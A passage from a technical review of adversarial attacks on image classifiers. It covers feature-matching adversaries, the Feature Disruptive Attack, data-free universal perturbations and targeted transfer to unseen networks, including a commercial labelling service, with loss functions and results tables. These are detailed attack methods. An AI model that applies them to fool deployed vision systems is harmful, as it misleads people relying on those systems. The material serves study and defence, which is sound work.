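The altered picture's hidden representation had also moved far from the source's. With a limit of 10, only 8% of altered pictures were closer to their source than two pictures of the source's class are to each other on average.

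Matching was harder near the input. At Conv2, the second convolutional layer, the ratio was 0.66 with a limit of 10 and 0.45 with a limit of 25. One likely reason is the number of activations. FC7 has only 4,096, and an attacker can adjust 154,587 colour values to match them, so there are usually many ways to produce a small change in the activations. Conv2 has 186,624 activations, more than there are colour values, so an exact match is generally impossible. The number of activations cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Norm2, the normalization layer that follows, has less than a quarter as many (43,264) and its ratios were almost the same as Conv2's.

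The researchers also reconstructed pictures from the activations at several layers. For an altered photograph, the reconstructions from lower layers looked more like the source and those from higher layers looked more like the guide. The change towards the guide almost always began at the targeted layer. When they targeted the third convolutional layer, its reconstruction was a mixture of source and guide.

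These reconstructions seem to conflict with the attacks, because if an image can be recovered from its representation, two different images should not share one. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* suggests that the attacks depend on noise patterns that are very unlikely to occur in natural images. A representation could then distinguish natural images from one another but fail to distinguish a natural image from an altered one.

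### Why the label follows the guide

Sabour and colleagues took 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and altered the source image in each pair to match the guide image's representation at FC7, changing no pixel value by more than 10. CaffeNet gave the altered source the guide's label in 95% of cases and never gave it the source's original label. Five other networks, including GoogLeNet and two versions of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, gave the guide's label in 97% to 100% of cases.

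The last layer of the network explains this result. The score for class i is

Z_i = w_i · φ + b_i

where φ is the list of FC7 activations, w_i is the list of weights for that class and b_i is a constant. Let y be the guide's label and j any other class. If the altered picture's representation differs from the guide's by d, then y leads j in the altered picture by

(Z_y − Z_j) + (w_y − w_j) · d

where Z_y and Z_j are the scores for the guide. The second term is most harmful to y when d points directly against w_y − w_j, and it then equals −‖w_y − w_j‖ × ‖d‖. So y is certain to stay ahead of j if

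‖d‖ < (Z_y − Z_j) / ‖w_y − w_j‖

When this holds for every rival class j, the classifier must give the altered picture the guide's label. This is guaranteed if the distance between the altered picture's representation and the guide's is less than the smallest of the 999 ratios. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues use the same distance formula in DeepFool, but apply it to pixels instead of activations.

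In the example with two activations, let the weights be (3, 0) for "aeroplane", (0, 4) for "dog" and (0, 0) for "cat", with no constants.

| Picture | Activations | Aeroplane | Dog | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | (1, 4) | 3 | 16 | 0 |
| Guide | (5, 1) | 15 | 4 | 0 |

For the guide, the ratio is 11/5 = 2.2 for "dog" and 15/3 = 5 for "cat". The safe radius is the smaller of these, 2.2. The source's hidden representation starts at a distance of 5 from the guide's. Once the attack brings that distance below 2.2, or 44% of its starting value, the classifier must label the altered image "aeroplane".

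CaffeNet's average of 12% is a much closer match, but the safe radius varies between guides, and Sabour and colleagues do not report the margins needed to calculate it. The radius is small for a guide that CaffeNet only narrowly assigns to its class. This may explain the 5% of cases with a third label, since a small error in the match could give a similar class a higher score than the guide's.

For lower layers, the remaining calculation is not linear, but a Lipschitz bound gives a similar guarantee. Szegedy and colleagues' bounds for AlexNet's three fully connected layers multiply to about 50. If the guide's top score leads by M, the image is certain to get the guide's label once its representation entering those layers is within M / (√2 × 50), or about M/71, of the guide's. Targeting a lower layer adds more factors to the product, so the guarantee requires a closer match, even though lower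 layers are harder to match. The bounds are loose, so the image can still get the guide's label at much greater distances.

### A label without a match

An image can have the same label as the guide image even if their hidden representations are very different. *The Odds are Odd* (2019) shows this for two classes, y and z. The difference between their scores depends on the hidden layer only through the direction w_z − w_y, so the most efficient way to change that difference is to move the activations along this direction and no other.

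In the example, the direction from "dog" to "aeroplane" is (3, −4). Moving the source's activations 2.6 along it brings them to (2.56, 1.92), where both scores are 7.68. Any further movement in this direction changes the label to "aeroplane". A label attack that minimises the change stops there, although the representation is still about 2.6 from the guide's and outside the safe radius.

A real layer can vary in many more ways without changing the class scores. CaffeNet's 1,000 scores depend on at most 1,000 independent directions in the 4,096-dimensional FC7 layer, so at least 3,096 independent directions have no effect on any score. If the small example had a third activation with a weight of zero for every class, the representations (5, 1, 0) and (5, 1, 50) would have identical scores, although they are 50 apart.

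An attacker cannot use all of this freedom, because ReLU activations are never negative and the attacker can reach only activations that some image within the perturbation budget produces. But neither these restrictions nor the label objective pushes the representation towards that of a natural image.

### Comparing the two kinds of adversarial image

Sabour and colleagues checked whether this difference appears in practice by comparing their images with label adversaries made by Szegedy and colleagues' method.

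Their first test measured how crowded the space around a representation is. They took the average distance from a point to its three nearest neighbours, and ranked the point by this distance among all training pictures with the same label. Two points that lie close together should have similar ranks, and for the feature adversaries they did. At FC7 in CaffeNet, the altered picture had exactly the same three nearest neighbours as its guide in 71% of pairs, and at least two of the three in 95%. A label adversary's rank had little relation even to that of its nearest neighbour, which suggests that label adversaries were not close to any natural picture.

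The second test checks whether a representation fits the pattern formed by the natural pictures around it. The researchers chose 15 of the guide's 20 nearest neighbours at random and fitted a Gaussian distribution to them, centred on the guide. This distribution is wide in the few directions in which the neighbours vary and narrow in all the others, so a point displaced in an unusual direction gets a low likelihood even if it is fairly close to the centre. The feature adversaries fitted well, whether or not the network had seen the guide in training, but the label adversaries fitted badly even when the distribution was centred on their own nearest neighbour.

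The attack that produces feature adversaries minimises their distance to the guide, where the distribution peaks, so any that come close enough to the guide will fit the distribution well. A second measure, which compares the directions from the altered picture to its neighbours with the directions from the guide to those neighbours, has the same weakness. The poor fit of the label adversaries is more informative than this good fit, because the way they are constructed does not determine it in advance.

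The third comparison counts active units, meaning those with an activation above zero. The table gives the number of units active for both the source and the altered picture, divided by the number active for at least one of them.

| Layer | Feature adversaries | Label adversaries |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 78% | 94% |
| C3 | 60% | 85% |
| C5 | 33% | 70% |
| FC7 | 12% | 39% |

C1, C3 and C5 are convolutional layers, numbered from the input. By layer FC7, a feature adversary shares almost no active units with its source image, while a label adversary still shares well over a third.

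An overlap of 12% may be due to chance. If two unrelated pictures each activated a random fifth of the units, 4% of all units would be active for both and 36% for at least one, which is an overlap of 11%. Sabour and colleagues give no figure for unrelated photographs, so it is unclear how much of the source's pattern remains.

Some of the gap between the columns could also come from perturbation size. The label attack searches for the smallest change that works, whereas the feature attack may use its whole budget. The difference at C1, only one layer from the pixels, fits this explanation. Comparing the attacks at equal L2 norms would show how much of the gap comes from the objective.

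In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) found a similar pattern by comparing an image's representation at each layer with those of the training images and looking at the labels of the 75 nearest. For label attacks such as FGSM and the Carlini-Wagner attack, the neighbours often belonged to the correct class in early layers and gradually shifted to the wrong class in later ones. Because their classifier uses the neighbours' labels at every layer, it correctly classified some adversarial examples that had fooled the network alone.

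Label attacks can still move a representation a long way. *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017) found that many adversarial images had representations at the last convolutional layer that were far from those of real pictures of their original class, and that most had moved towards those of the target class. A label attack may therefore make an image's representation roughly resemble the target class as a side effect, whereas feature matching requires it to resemble that of one particular picture, including details that the classifier does not need.

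### Does linearity explain the match?

Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. Sabour and colleagues tested this explanation on hidden layers by replacing the network with a linear approximation around the source:

φ_k(x + δ) ≈ φ_k(x) + Jδ

Here J is the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each activation changes with each pixel value. They looked for the perturbation within the usual limit that brought this approximation closest to the guide, then measured how close the real network's activations came. If the layer were linear within that limit, this perturbation would match the guide as closely as the full attack does.

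With a limit of 10, the full attack reduced the distance at FC7 to 12% of its starting value, while the linearised attack never reduced it to less than 80%, even with larger limits. Sabour and colleagues conclude that linearity may not explain feature adversaries.

ReLU at the target layer could explain much of this failure on its own. The reported counts of active units imply that the activations were taken after ReLU. If a unit is inactive for the source image, a very small change to the image generally leaves it at zero. Its row of the Jacobian is then all zeros, so the linear approximation predicts that no perturbation can activate it. For example, suppose the source's activations are (3, 0) and the guide's are (0, 3), which are 4.24 apart. The approximation can reduce the first activation to 0 but cannot change the second, so the smallest distance it can predict is 3, or 71% of the original.

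At FC7, the altered images shared only 12% of active units with the source. Because these images closely copy their guides, the source and guide probably share few active units too. The linearised attack would then have had little chance of getting far below 80%, even if the layers underneath were perfectly linear. Matching the values before the final ReLU would test those layers more fairly.

The full attack recomputes the gradient as the image changes, so it can increase a unit's activation once further changes to the image begin to affect that unit. Repeated label attacks also benefit from this, but they may need to change only one combination of activations. Matching a hidden representation requires thousands of activations to be right at once, including many that the first gradient cannot affect.

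The researchers also tried a one-step, FGSM-style version with the distance to the guide as the loss. Its representations fitted the local Gaussian less well than those from the full attack. The researchers do not treat this experiment as a test of the linearity hypothesis.

### Networks that had learned nothing

To test whether training creates the weakness, Sabour and colleagues ran the attack on CaffeNet with random weights. They used the distribution that normally supplies the starting weights for training, and also an orthonormal version, in which the weight vectors are perpendicular to one another and have equal length. The table gives the average distance ratio for a limit of 10.

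| Layer | Trained | Random, orthonormal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Norm2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| FC7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

At FC7, the match was as close on the orthonormal network as on the trained one. With a limit of 25, all three networks reached a ratio of 0.04 or 0.05. The researchers suggest that the network's structure may be a significant cause.

A random network has learned no patterns from the data, so learned patterns cannot be necessary for a close match. But the ratio doesn't show how far apart the two images' representations were to begin with. If a random network gives all photographs similar representations, a small change can cover most of the distance between two of them. The result for the trained network is more serious, because a trained network normally keeps different classes far enough apart to label them correctly.

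### What happens on other networks

Sabour and colleagues also tested each network on the altered pictures made using the other networks. On average, the networks gave 54% of these pictures a wrong label, but usually not the guide's. The attack had matched activations in one network, and another network has different weights, so it produces different activations for the same two pictures.

The 54% figure probably overstates the effect of the attack, because these networks also made mistakes on unaltered photographs. Even Inception v3, a later and more accurate network, mislabelled about 22% of clean pictures in Kurakin and colleagues' tests. Sabour and colleagues give no error rate for the unaltered sources, so the increase caused by the attack is unknown. Inkawhich and colleagues later got much better targeted transfer from feature matching, and found that the choice of layer mattered.

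### Digits and fine-tuned networks

On LeNet, a small network for low-resolution pictures, Sabour and colleagues' method worked for only some images from MNIST and CIFAR-10. For others, they had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide image became visible.

Papernot and McDaniel had similar trouble when they used feature matching against their own nearest-neighbour classifier. They targeted the first layer and chose as the guide the image from another class whose first-layer representation was already closest to the original's. On MNIST, the attack succeeded for 19.6% of digits with pixel changes limited to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. On SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, it succeeded for 70.0% with a limit of 0.1. Many of the successful images were ambiguous to a person, and in others the wrong digit had become visible. They attribute this to the choice of the first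 layer. An early representation stays close to the pixels, so copying it means copying much of the guide's appearance.

Those results made the nearest-neighbour classifier look fairly robust on MNIST, but *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2019) showed that the attack's goal had been stricter than necessary. An altered image fools this classifier if enough of its nearest training pictures belong to the wrong class, whichever pictures they are. Sitawarin and Wagner therefore moved each digit towards a group of training pictures from the wrong class, at all layers together. Their attack didn't reward moving closer to a picture that was already near enough to count as a neighbour.

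With a perturbation limit of 0.2, copying one guide image's first-layer representation reduced the classifier's accuracy from 98.8% on unaltered digits to 88.9%. The new attack reduced it to 17.4%. Feature matching is therefore a poor measure of a classifier's robustness, since it may fail only because the altered image could not match one particular representation.

Sabour and colleagues describe a second failure, in a version of CaffeNet further trained to recognise the visual style of Flickr photographs. Matching the guide's class scores was easy, but attempts to match its FC7 representation often ended far from it. They suggest that the extra training had distorted FC7 into a less general representation, in which Euclidean distance was no longer a useful measure. Matching the scores is also a weaker requirement, because FC7 can differ in any way that does not change them.

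### Newer networks

Sabour and colleagues attacked only convolutional networks, most of them from the first few years after AlexNet and none adversarially trained. The results are good evidence that accurate classifiers of that period could be made to give very different photographs similar representations, but they cannot show whether later designs have the same weakness.

In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) repeated the experiment on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers. Attention layers update each list using information from the other patches. They mainly tested the image encoder of ImageBind, which has 630 million parameters and produces a final representation, or embedding, of 1,024 numbers. ImageBind also gives text an embedding of the same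 kind, so it can label a picture by finding the text label with the most similar embedding.

The researchers minimised the same squared distance with plain gradient descent, which took between about 3,000 and 25,000 steps depending on the step size. The altered pictures looked the same as the originals, and the researchers had to multiply the differences by 50 to make them visible in print. ImageBind then gave each altered picture the label of the picture whose embedding it copied. For example, it gave altered pictures of a church, some golf carts and a cauliflower the label of a photograph of a boy with a fish. The method also worked on pictures from three datasets and on several other transformers, including BEiT, DeiT and Swin.

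The number of dimensions again favours the attacker. ImageBind turns 150,528 colour values into an embedding of 1,024 numbers. Around any picture, there are therefore at least 149,504 independent directions in which a very small change leaves the embedding almost unaffected, and up to 1,024 in which the embedding can change quickly. Salman and colleagues found that the directions their attack followed changed the embedding about a hundred times as fast as random directions, and about ten thousand times as fast as directions chosen to have no effect.

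Salman and colleagues also found that the similarity between the embeddings changed roughly linearly as they blended the original picture into the altered one. This need not conflict with the failure of the linearised attack on CaffeNet, because the tests differ. Salman's group examined a path whose end point they had already found by recomputing the gradient thousands of times, whereas Sabour and colleagues tried to find the end point from a single linear approximation. A path can be nearly straight and still be hard to find from its starting point. The transformer's embedding also has a quarter as many numbers as FC7, and no final ReLU to make half the target unreachable.

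Salman and colleagues convincingly show that feature matching works on modern architectures. They report success on every picture they used and show many examples, but they set no fixed pixel budget and report no success rate over a random sample. Their results therefore cannot show whether transformers are easier or harder to attack than CaffeNet.

Later attacks mostly still steer a representation but change what they match. Gao, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment*, object to comparing convolutional activations position by position. An image's class doesn't depend on where the cat appears, but the usual distance penalises an altered image whose cat-like activations are in a different place from the guide image's. They instead compare statistics of the activations that do not depend on position.

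In a transformer, the attacker must also choose among several kinds of activation within a layer. *V-Attack* (2025) targets the values, the lists of numbers that attention mixes between patches, on the grounds that they describe each patch's content more distinctly than the layer's final output does. Some guide images disrupt an encoder much more than others, so *PA-Attack* (2026), an attack on the image encoders of vision-language models, replaces the single guide image with a prototype. It clusters the stored features of many guide images and uses the clusters to choose a direction for the attack.

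## The Feature Disruptive Attack

The Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) of Ganeshan and colleagues disturbs the activations at every layer of the network, producing a wrong label as a by-product. It needs neither a guide image, as a feature-matching attack does, nor a label to move towards or away from, as a label attack does.

### What a label attack leaves behind

Ganeshan and colleagues first asked whether the hidden features of an adversarial example still contain usable information about the original picture. They tested this on VGG-16, an ImageNet network with 16 weight layers, using feature inversion, which searches for a picture whose representation is close to a given one. When they used PGD to alter a picture towards its least likely label, the picture rebuilt from the altered picture's features looked very similar to the one rebuilt from the original's features. This fits Sabour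 and colleagues' finding that many of the units active for a source picture stay active for its label adversary.

The researchers link this to the tendency of untargeted attacks to produce a class similar to the original. They also link it to a weakness of attacks that target the least likely label. These attacks can produce a very different class, but they often leave the original label with a fairly high score.

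### Two rank measures

The usual measure of success is the fooling rate, the share of pictures whose label changes. It treats both of these results as complete successes, so Ganeshan and colleagues added two measures based on the order of the class scores, with the highest score ranked 1:

- New Label's Old Rank (NLOR) is the rank that the new label had before the attack.
- Old Label's New Rank (OLNR) is the rank that the old label has after it.

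Suppose a network has five classes and labels a photograph "hound". The table shows its probabilities before and after three possible attacks.

| | Hound | Terrier | Cat | Bus | Aeroplane | NLOR | OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photograph | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% | | |
| First attack | 30% | 50% | 14% | 4% | 2% | 2 | 2 |
| Second attack | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% | 60% | 5 | 2 |
| Third attack | 3% | 5% | 12% | 50% | 30% | 4 | 5 |

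The first attack only swaps the top two labels. The second produces the least likely label but leaves "hound" in second place, and the third gives an unrelated label and moves "hound" to the bottom.

ImageNet networks have 1,000 classes, so wrong labels picked at random would have an average NLOR of 501. Ganeshan and colleagues average both measures only over the pictures whose label changed, so an attack can score well even if it often fails to change the label.

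### The objective, layer by layer

FDA tries to weaken the activations that support the current prediction and strengthen the rest. Nobody knows exactly which activations support a prediction, so Ganeshan and colleagues approximate. At each position in a convolutional layer, they take the clean image's average activation across all channels. They treat activations above this average as supporting the prediction, although they accept that not every strong activation does.

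For layer i, let s_i(x + δ) be the list of activations in the altered picture that were above average in the clean one, and w_i(x + δ) the list of those that were below average. The attack solves

maximise Σ_i [ log ‖w_i(x + δ)‖₂ − log ‖s_i(x + δ)‖₂ ] subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The sum covers every layer with a non-linear function such as ReLU. Suppose a layer has a single position with four channels, and the clean activations are (4, 3, 1, 0). Their average is 2, so the first two channels count as support. The layer's term is ln 1 − ln 5 = −1.61. If the attack changes the activations to (0.8, 0.6, 4, 3), the term becomes ln 5 − ln 1 = 1.61.

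The logarithms stop layers with large activations from dominating the sum, because halving the length of s_i always adds 0.69. The objective also has a useful gradient at the clean picture. An attacker who maximised the distance from the clean representation would need a random first step, because the squared distance has zero gradient there.

### Comparison with label attacks

Ganeshan and colleagues compared FDA with three versions of PGD on 5,000 ImageNet-style pictures. The first version raises the loss for the label the network currently predicts, the second uses Carlini and Wagner's margin, and the third moves the image towards the least likely label. Every attack took five steps of one grey level, with ε = 4. The table gives the results for ResNet-152 and for PNASNet, a large network designed by automated search.

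| Network and attack | Fooling rate | NLOR | OLNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, away from current label | 99.5% | 21 | 247 |
| ResNet-152, margin | 99.6% | 5 | 22 |
| ResNet-152, towards least likely label | 88.2% | 594 | 90 |
| ResNet-152, FDA | 97.7% | 413 | 380 |
| PNASNet, away from current label | 92.6% | 124 | 336 |
| PNASNet, margin | 92.4% | 59 | 71 |
| PNASNet, towards least likely label | 81.4% | 319 | 119 |
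| PNASNet, FDA | 99.0% | 474 | 512 |

FDA did well on both rank measures, while each label attack did well on at most one. FDA's NLOR was not far from 501, so its new labels had ranked almost as low before the attack as labels picked at random. On ResNet-152 and VGG-16, however, two of the label attacks changed the network's label on slightly more images than FDA did. Ganeshan and colleagues attribute the label attacks' weaker results on PNASNet to vanishing gradients, which FDA may largely avoid by taking a gradient from every layer.

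FDA's advantage was smaller on a network trained with adversarial logit pairing, a form of adversarial training that also trains the network to give similar logits to an image and its adversarial version. With ε = 16 and ten steps, PGD away from the current label had a higher fooling rate than FDA (97.0% compared with 94.3%) and a higher OLNR (302 compared with 241). FDA's NLOR was still much higher (260 compared with 42).

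The researchers also directly measured how much each attack changed the last hidden layer's activations, using the cosine distance between the activations for the clean and altered images. This distance is 0 when the two lists of activations point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. On ResNet-152 it was 0.81 for FDA and between 0.37 and 0.60 for the label attacks. On Inception v3 the gap nearly disappeared, with 0.55 for FDA and 0.51 for PGD away from the current label.

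### Captions and style transfer

A caption generator outputs a sentence, so it has no class label to change. Ganeshan and colleagues attacked Show-and-Tell, a captioning system built on Inception v3. They computed the altered pictures using only the original Inception v3 classifier. Show-and-Tell contains a different version, which its developers had trained for another 2 million steps.

They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures agreement with human-written captions, and SPICE, which compares the objects and relations the captions mention. The perturbation limit was 8 grey levels.

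| Input | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 103.2 | 18.1 |
| PGD, away from current label | 48.0 | 9.6 |
| PGD, towards least likely label | 47.1 | 9.5 |
| FDA | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| White noise | 2.8 | 1.0 |

FDA made the captions almost as bad as those for pure noise. The label attacks roughly halved the caption scores, so they also damaged the features, but the captioner could still recover much of the content.

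These results also show that cosine distance is a poor guide to whether features remain usable. On Inception v3, PGD that pushed images away from their current label changed the last hidden layer's features about as much as FDA did, but the captions for FDA's images were far worse. Ganeshan and colleagues suggest that a label attack may only change the features so that they support a similar object, which would leave much of the caption correct.

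FDA reduced the CIDEr score from 94.9 to 4.1 when applied to the captioning system itself. An attack designed specifically for captioning reduced the score to 10.8, but it can also target a chosen caption.

Style transfer redraws a photograph in the style of another picture, such as a painting. One method repeatedly adjusts an image until its deep features combine the photograph's content with the painting's style. It worked normally on photographs altered by PGD, but not on those altered by FDA. A faster method trains a network to produce the stylised picture in one pass. This network has no class scores for PGD to use, but FDA needs only its hidden layers. An attacker could instead maximise the change in the output picture. The evidence for style transfer is a set of example pictures, with no success rates.

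### Fast Feature Fool

FDA computes a new perturbation for each picture, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that fools the network when added to most pictures. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had computed such patterns from large numbers of training pictures. Mopuri and Garg (2017) showed in *Fast Feature Fool* that an attacker could compute them without any training pictures, by making the pattern activate the network's features as strongly as possible.

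They feed the perturbation into the network by itself and solve

minimise −log( Π_i m_i(δ) ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ < 10

where m_i(δ) is the average activation at convolutional layer i after ReLU, and the limit is in grey levels. The log of a product is a sum of logs, so doubling the average activation always lowers the loss by 0.69, whether that average was 2 or 0.1. If the objective simply added the averages, the attack could concentrate on the layers with the largest activations. Mopuri and Garg found that the product worked better than the sum.

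When δ is added to a photograph, these spurious activations are meant to overwhelm the ones that depend on the photograph, with each layer passing the disturbance on to the next. The optimization does not test this directly, because it uses no photographs.

Mopuri and Garg measured fooling rates on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. The last column averages the results on the other four networks.

| Network used to compute δ | Fooling rate on that network | Average on the other four |
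|---|---|---|
| VGG-F | 81.6% | 41.3% |
| CaffeNet | 80.9% | 42.6% |
| GoogLeNet | 56.4% | 44.4% |
| VGG-16 | 47.1% | 41.5% |
| VGG-19 | 43.6% | 36.7% |

The attack worked best on the two shallowest networks, VGG-F and CaffeNet. On GoogLeNet it took about two minutes, compared with almost four hours for the method that uses training pictures. That method also depends on having the right pictures. When Mopuri and Garg gave it scene pictures from Places-205, its fooling rate on GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet was only 28.2%.

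The claim to use no data applies only to computing the perturbation's gradients. Mopuri and Garg used 1,000 held-out images to choose which version of the perturbation to keep.

Ganeshan and colleagues adapted a later version of this method to individual images and got poor results. A likely reason is that raising every activation also strengthens the ones that support the correct label. FDA suppresses those activations.

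### Later data-free perturbations

That later version, GD-UAP, uses the L2 norm of each layer's activations instead of their average. It can also add the perturbation to random noise, which stands in for a photograph, before feeding it into the network. In *Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation with Pseudo-semantic Prior*, Lee, Song and Son (2025) replace the noise with something more like a picture. They noticed that a network classifies universal perturbations as objects. It labelled one whole pattern "safe" and smaller regions "brain coral", "puck" and "slot". Their method cuts out such regions, enlarges them and uses them as training pictures, giving more weight to those that the current perturbation affects least.

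With a limit of 10 grey levels, the method's fooling rate averaged 89.95% over five convolutional networks, compared with 70.88% for GD-UAP. On VGG-16 it reached 96.3%, against 47.1% for Fast Feature Fool.

The method does not work well on vision transformers. A perturbation computed on one such transformer, DeiT3, changed only 9.5% of that network's labels, but an average of 43.1% on the five convolutional networks. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because the method was designed for convolutional networks. They describe limited transfer to transformers as a general weakness of universal perturbations, including those computed from real pictures.

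### Is damage to the features more severe?

Ganeshan and colleagues present FDA as a stronger attack because it causes more severe damage. In a system that uses only the top label, damage to the features matters only if it changes that label. The harm then depends on the new label, and that label's rank before the attack is only a rough guide to how harmful it is. Confusing two road signs could cause an accident even if the network had ranked them first and second, while an absurd label for a holiday photograph might do no harm.

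Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, therefore measure the difference in meaning between the old and new labels, and let the user set how large it must be to count as an error. They also generalise the fooling rate by counting a success only if the old label falls below rank K, that is, if its OLNR exceeds K. In 10,000 images, DeepFool never pushed the old label below third place and usually just swapped the top two, as one would expect, since it searches for the nearest class boundary.

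Many successful attacks cause only mild errors by this standard. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied 289,244 cases in which an adversarial example transferred to another network. In about 71% of them, the new label was already among the top five for the clean picture, so its NLOR was at most 5. Of the examples made from pictures of canines, 84.6% received another canine label. Ozbulak and colleagues question whether such errors should count as successful attacks.

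FDA damages systems that use the features, such as the captioner, more than the label attacks tested do. But the attacker can't control the result, so FDA doesn't help someone who needs the label "aeroplane" or a particular false caption.

### What the rank measures can miss

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack*, found that a label attack can beat FDA on both rank measures. Their loss takes the cross-entropy for the correct label y and subtracts the average cross-entropy over all K classes. The softmax terms cancel, which leaves

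(1/K) Σ_j Z_j − Z_y

For the dog photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, this loss is the mean logit minus the dog logit, or 1 − 2 = −1. Its gradient is −0.67 for the dog logit and +0.33 for each of the others. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient would be larger for the wrong class that already scores highest.

The table gives their results on ResNet-50 with ε = 16/255 and 20 steps.

| Objective | NLOR | OLNR |
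|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 160 | 712 |
| Margin | 21 | 350 |
| Least likely label | 889 | 490 |
| FDA | 517 | 609 |
| Zhang and colleagues' loss | 571 | 980 |

Even ordinary cross-entropy lowered the old label further than FDA did, contrary to most of the 2019 results. The 2019 tests mainly used smaller budgets and fewer steps, so part of FDA's earlier lead may have come from faster progress.

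NLOR and OLNR depend only on the order of the logits, so high values do not show that an attack has damaged the hidden features. Zhang and colleagues also report a lower cosine similarity for their loss than for FDA, but they probably computed it from logits too. Their average is −0.21, and cosine similarity cannot be negative in ResNet-50's last hidden layer, where no activation is negative. Running the captioning test with their loss would show whether it damages the features as much as FDA does.

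## Carrying a chosen label over to an unseen network

Szegedy and colleagues counted any wrong label as a success in their transfer tests. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) also checked whether the second network gave the label the attacker had chosen, and found that it hardly ever did.

### One surrogate

Liu and colleagues used five ImageNet networks: VGG-16, GoogLeNet, and ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. They selected 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and gave each a target label far from its real content. They then ran 100 steps of the Adam optimizer with no penalty on the size of the perturbation. The root mean square distortion averaged about 23 grey levels, compared with 1.7 for the ostrich images.

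The table shows the lowest and highest rates on the four networks that the attack had not used.

| Surrogate | Any wrong label (untargeted attack) | Chosen label (targeted attack) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 81–89% | 1–2% |
| ResNet-101 | 79–88% | 1–3% |
| ResNet-50 | 77–82% | 1–4% |
| VGG-16 | 78–95% | 1–2% |
| GoogLeNet | 61–81% | 0–1% |

Every targeted example produced the chosen label on the surrogate network used to create it. Larger perturbations did not help the label transfer to other networks. Even when the researchers counted any appearance of the target in the top five labels as a success, the highest transfer rate was 10%.

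To look for a reason, they altered one photograph in two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it, and mapped the labels that each network gave to the altered versions. The boundary around the correct label was in nearly the same place for all five networks, but farther out the networks gave different labels. A perturbation that makes one network mislabel an image therefore tends to make the others mislabel it too, but each may give it a different wrong label.

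Each network predicted at most 21 of the 1,000 labels across this whole map. This may explain why one-step attacks, which search along a single line, usually missed the chosen label even on the surrogate.

The gradients of different networks were almost perpendicular to one another. At least for large networks trained on ImageNet, this counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that a perturbation aligned with one network's weights will also align with another's.

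### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues reasoned that an example that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. With p_i(t) for the probability that surrogate i gives the target label t, their attack solves

minimise −log( Σ_i α_i p_i(t) ) + λ d(x, x + δ)

where d measures the size of the change and the weights α_i add up to 1. They weighted the surrogates equally. In each test they attacked four of the five networks together and tried the result on the fifth.

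| Network left out | Chosen label on that network |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 46% |
| ResNet-101 | 43% |
| ResNet-152 | 38% |
| VGG-16 | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 11% |

Each ResNet had two closely related networks among its surrogates, which may explain its higher rate. The distortion also rose to about 30 grey levels, but this probably accounts for little of the gain, since larger perturbations had not helped when only one surrogate was used.

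The objective averages the surrogates' probabilities for the chosen label, so the attack can reach a low loss while failing on one surrogate. If three networks give the label a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0, the average is 0.75 and the loss is only 0.29. In the experiment, the surrogates gave the chosen label to between 63% and 99% of the images.

Liu and colleagues also sent their images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose network and training data they did not know. Clarifai had its own list of labels, so the researchers judged by eye whether its answers were close to the target. They judged the answers close for 18% of the images computed on four surrogates and 2% of those computed on VGG-16 alone. For a picture of a rose hip with the target "stupa" (a Buddhist monument), the answers included "Buddha" and "temple".

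### Why cross-entropy stalls

Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that targeted attacks built on a single surrogate could transfer much better with a different loss and more steps. They argue that the gradient of cross-entropy becomes too small to improve the attack much further once the surrogate assigns the image the target label.

The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the target's logit, Z_t, is −1 + p_t, where p_t is the target's probability, so it shrinks to zero as p_t approaches 1. Zhao and colleagues instead minimise −Z_t, which they call the logit loss. Its gradient with respect to Z_t is always −1.

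| Target probability | Cross-entropy, target logit | Cross-entropy, all other logits combined | Logit loss, target logit | Logit loss, all other logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | −0.01 | +0.01 | −1 | 0 |

In the dog photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, suppose an attack raises only the "aeroplane" logit. The probability of "aeroplane" reaches 0.5 when its logit is 2.3 and 0.99 when it is 6.9. At 0.99, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to that logit is only a fiftieth of its size at 0.5. The surrogate already gives "aeroplane" nearly all the probability, but the image may have to be pushed much further towards "aeroplane" before another network predicts that label.

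*Logit Margin Matters* (2023) measured the gap between the target class's logit and those of the other classes on ResNet-50, averaged over 50 adversarial examples. With cross-entropy loss, the gap grew quickly in the first few steps and then levelled off. With the logit loss, it kept growing, although the logits of some other classes rose as well.

The shrinking gradient cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhao and colleagues' attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the picture is

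(1 − p_t) × (r − ∇Z_t)

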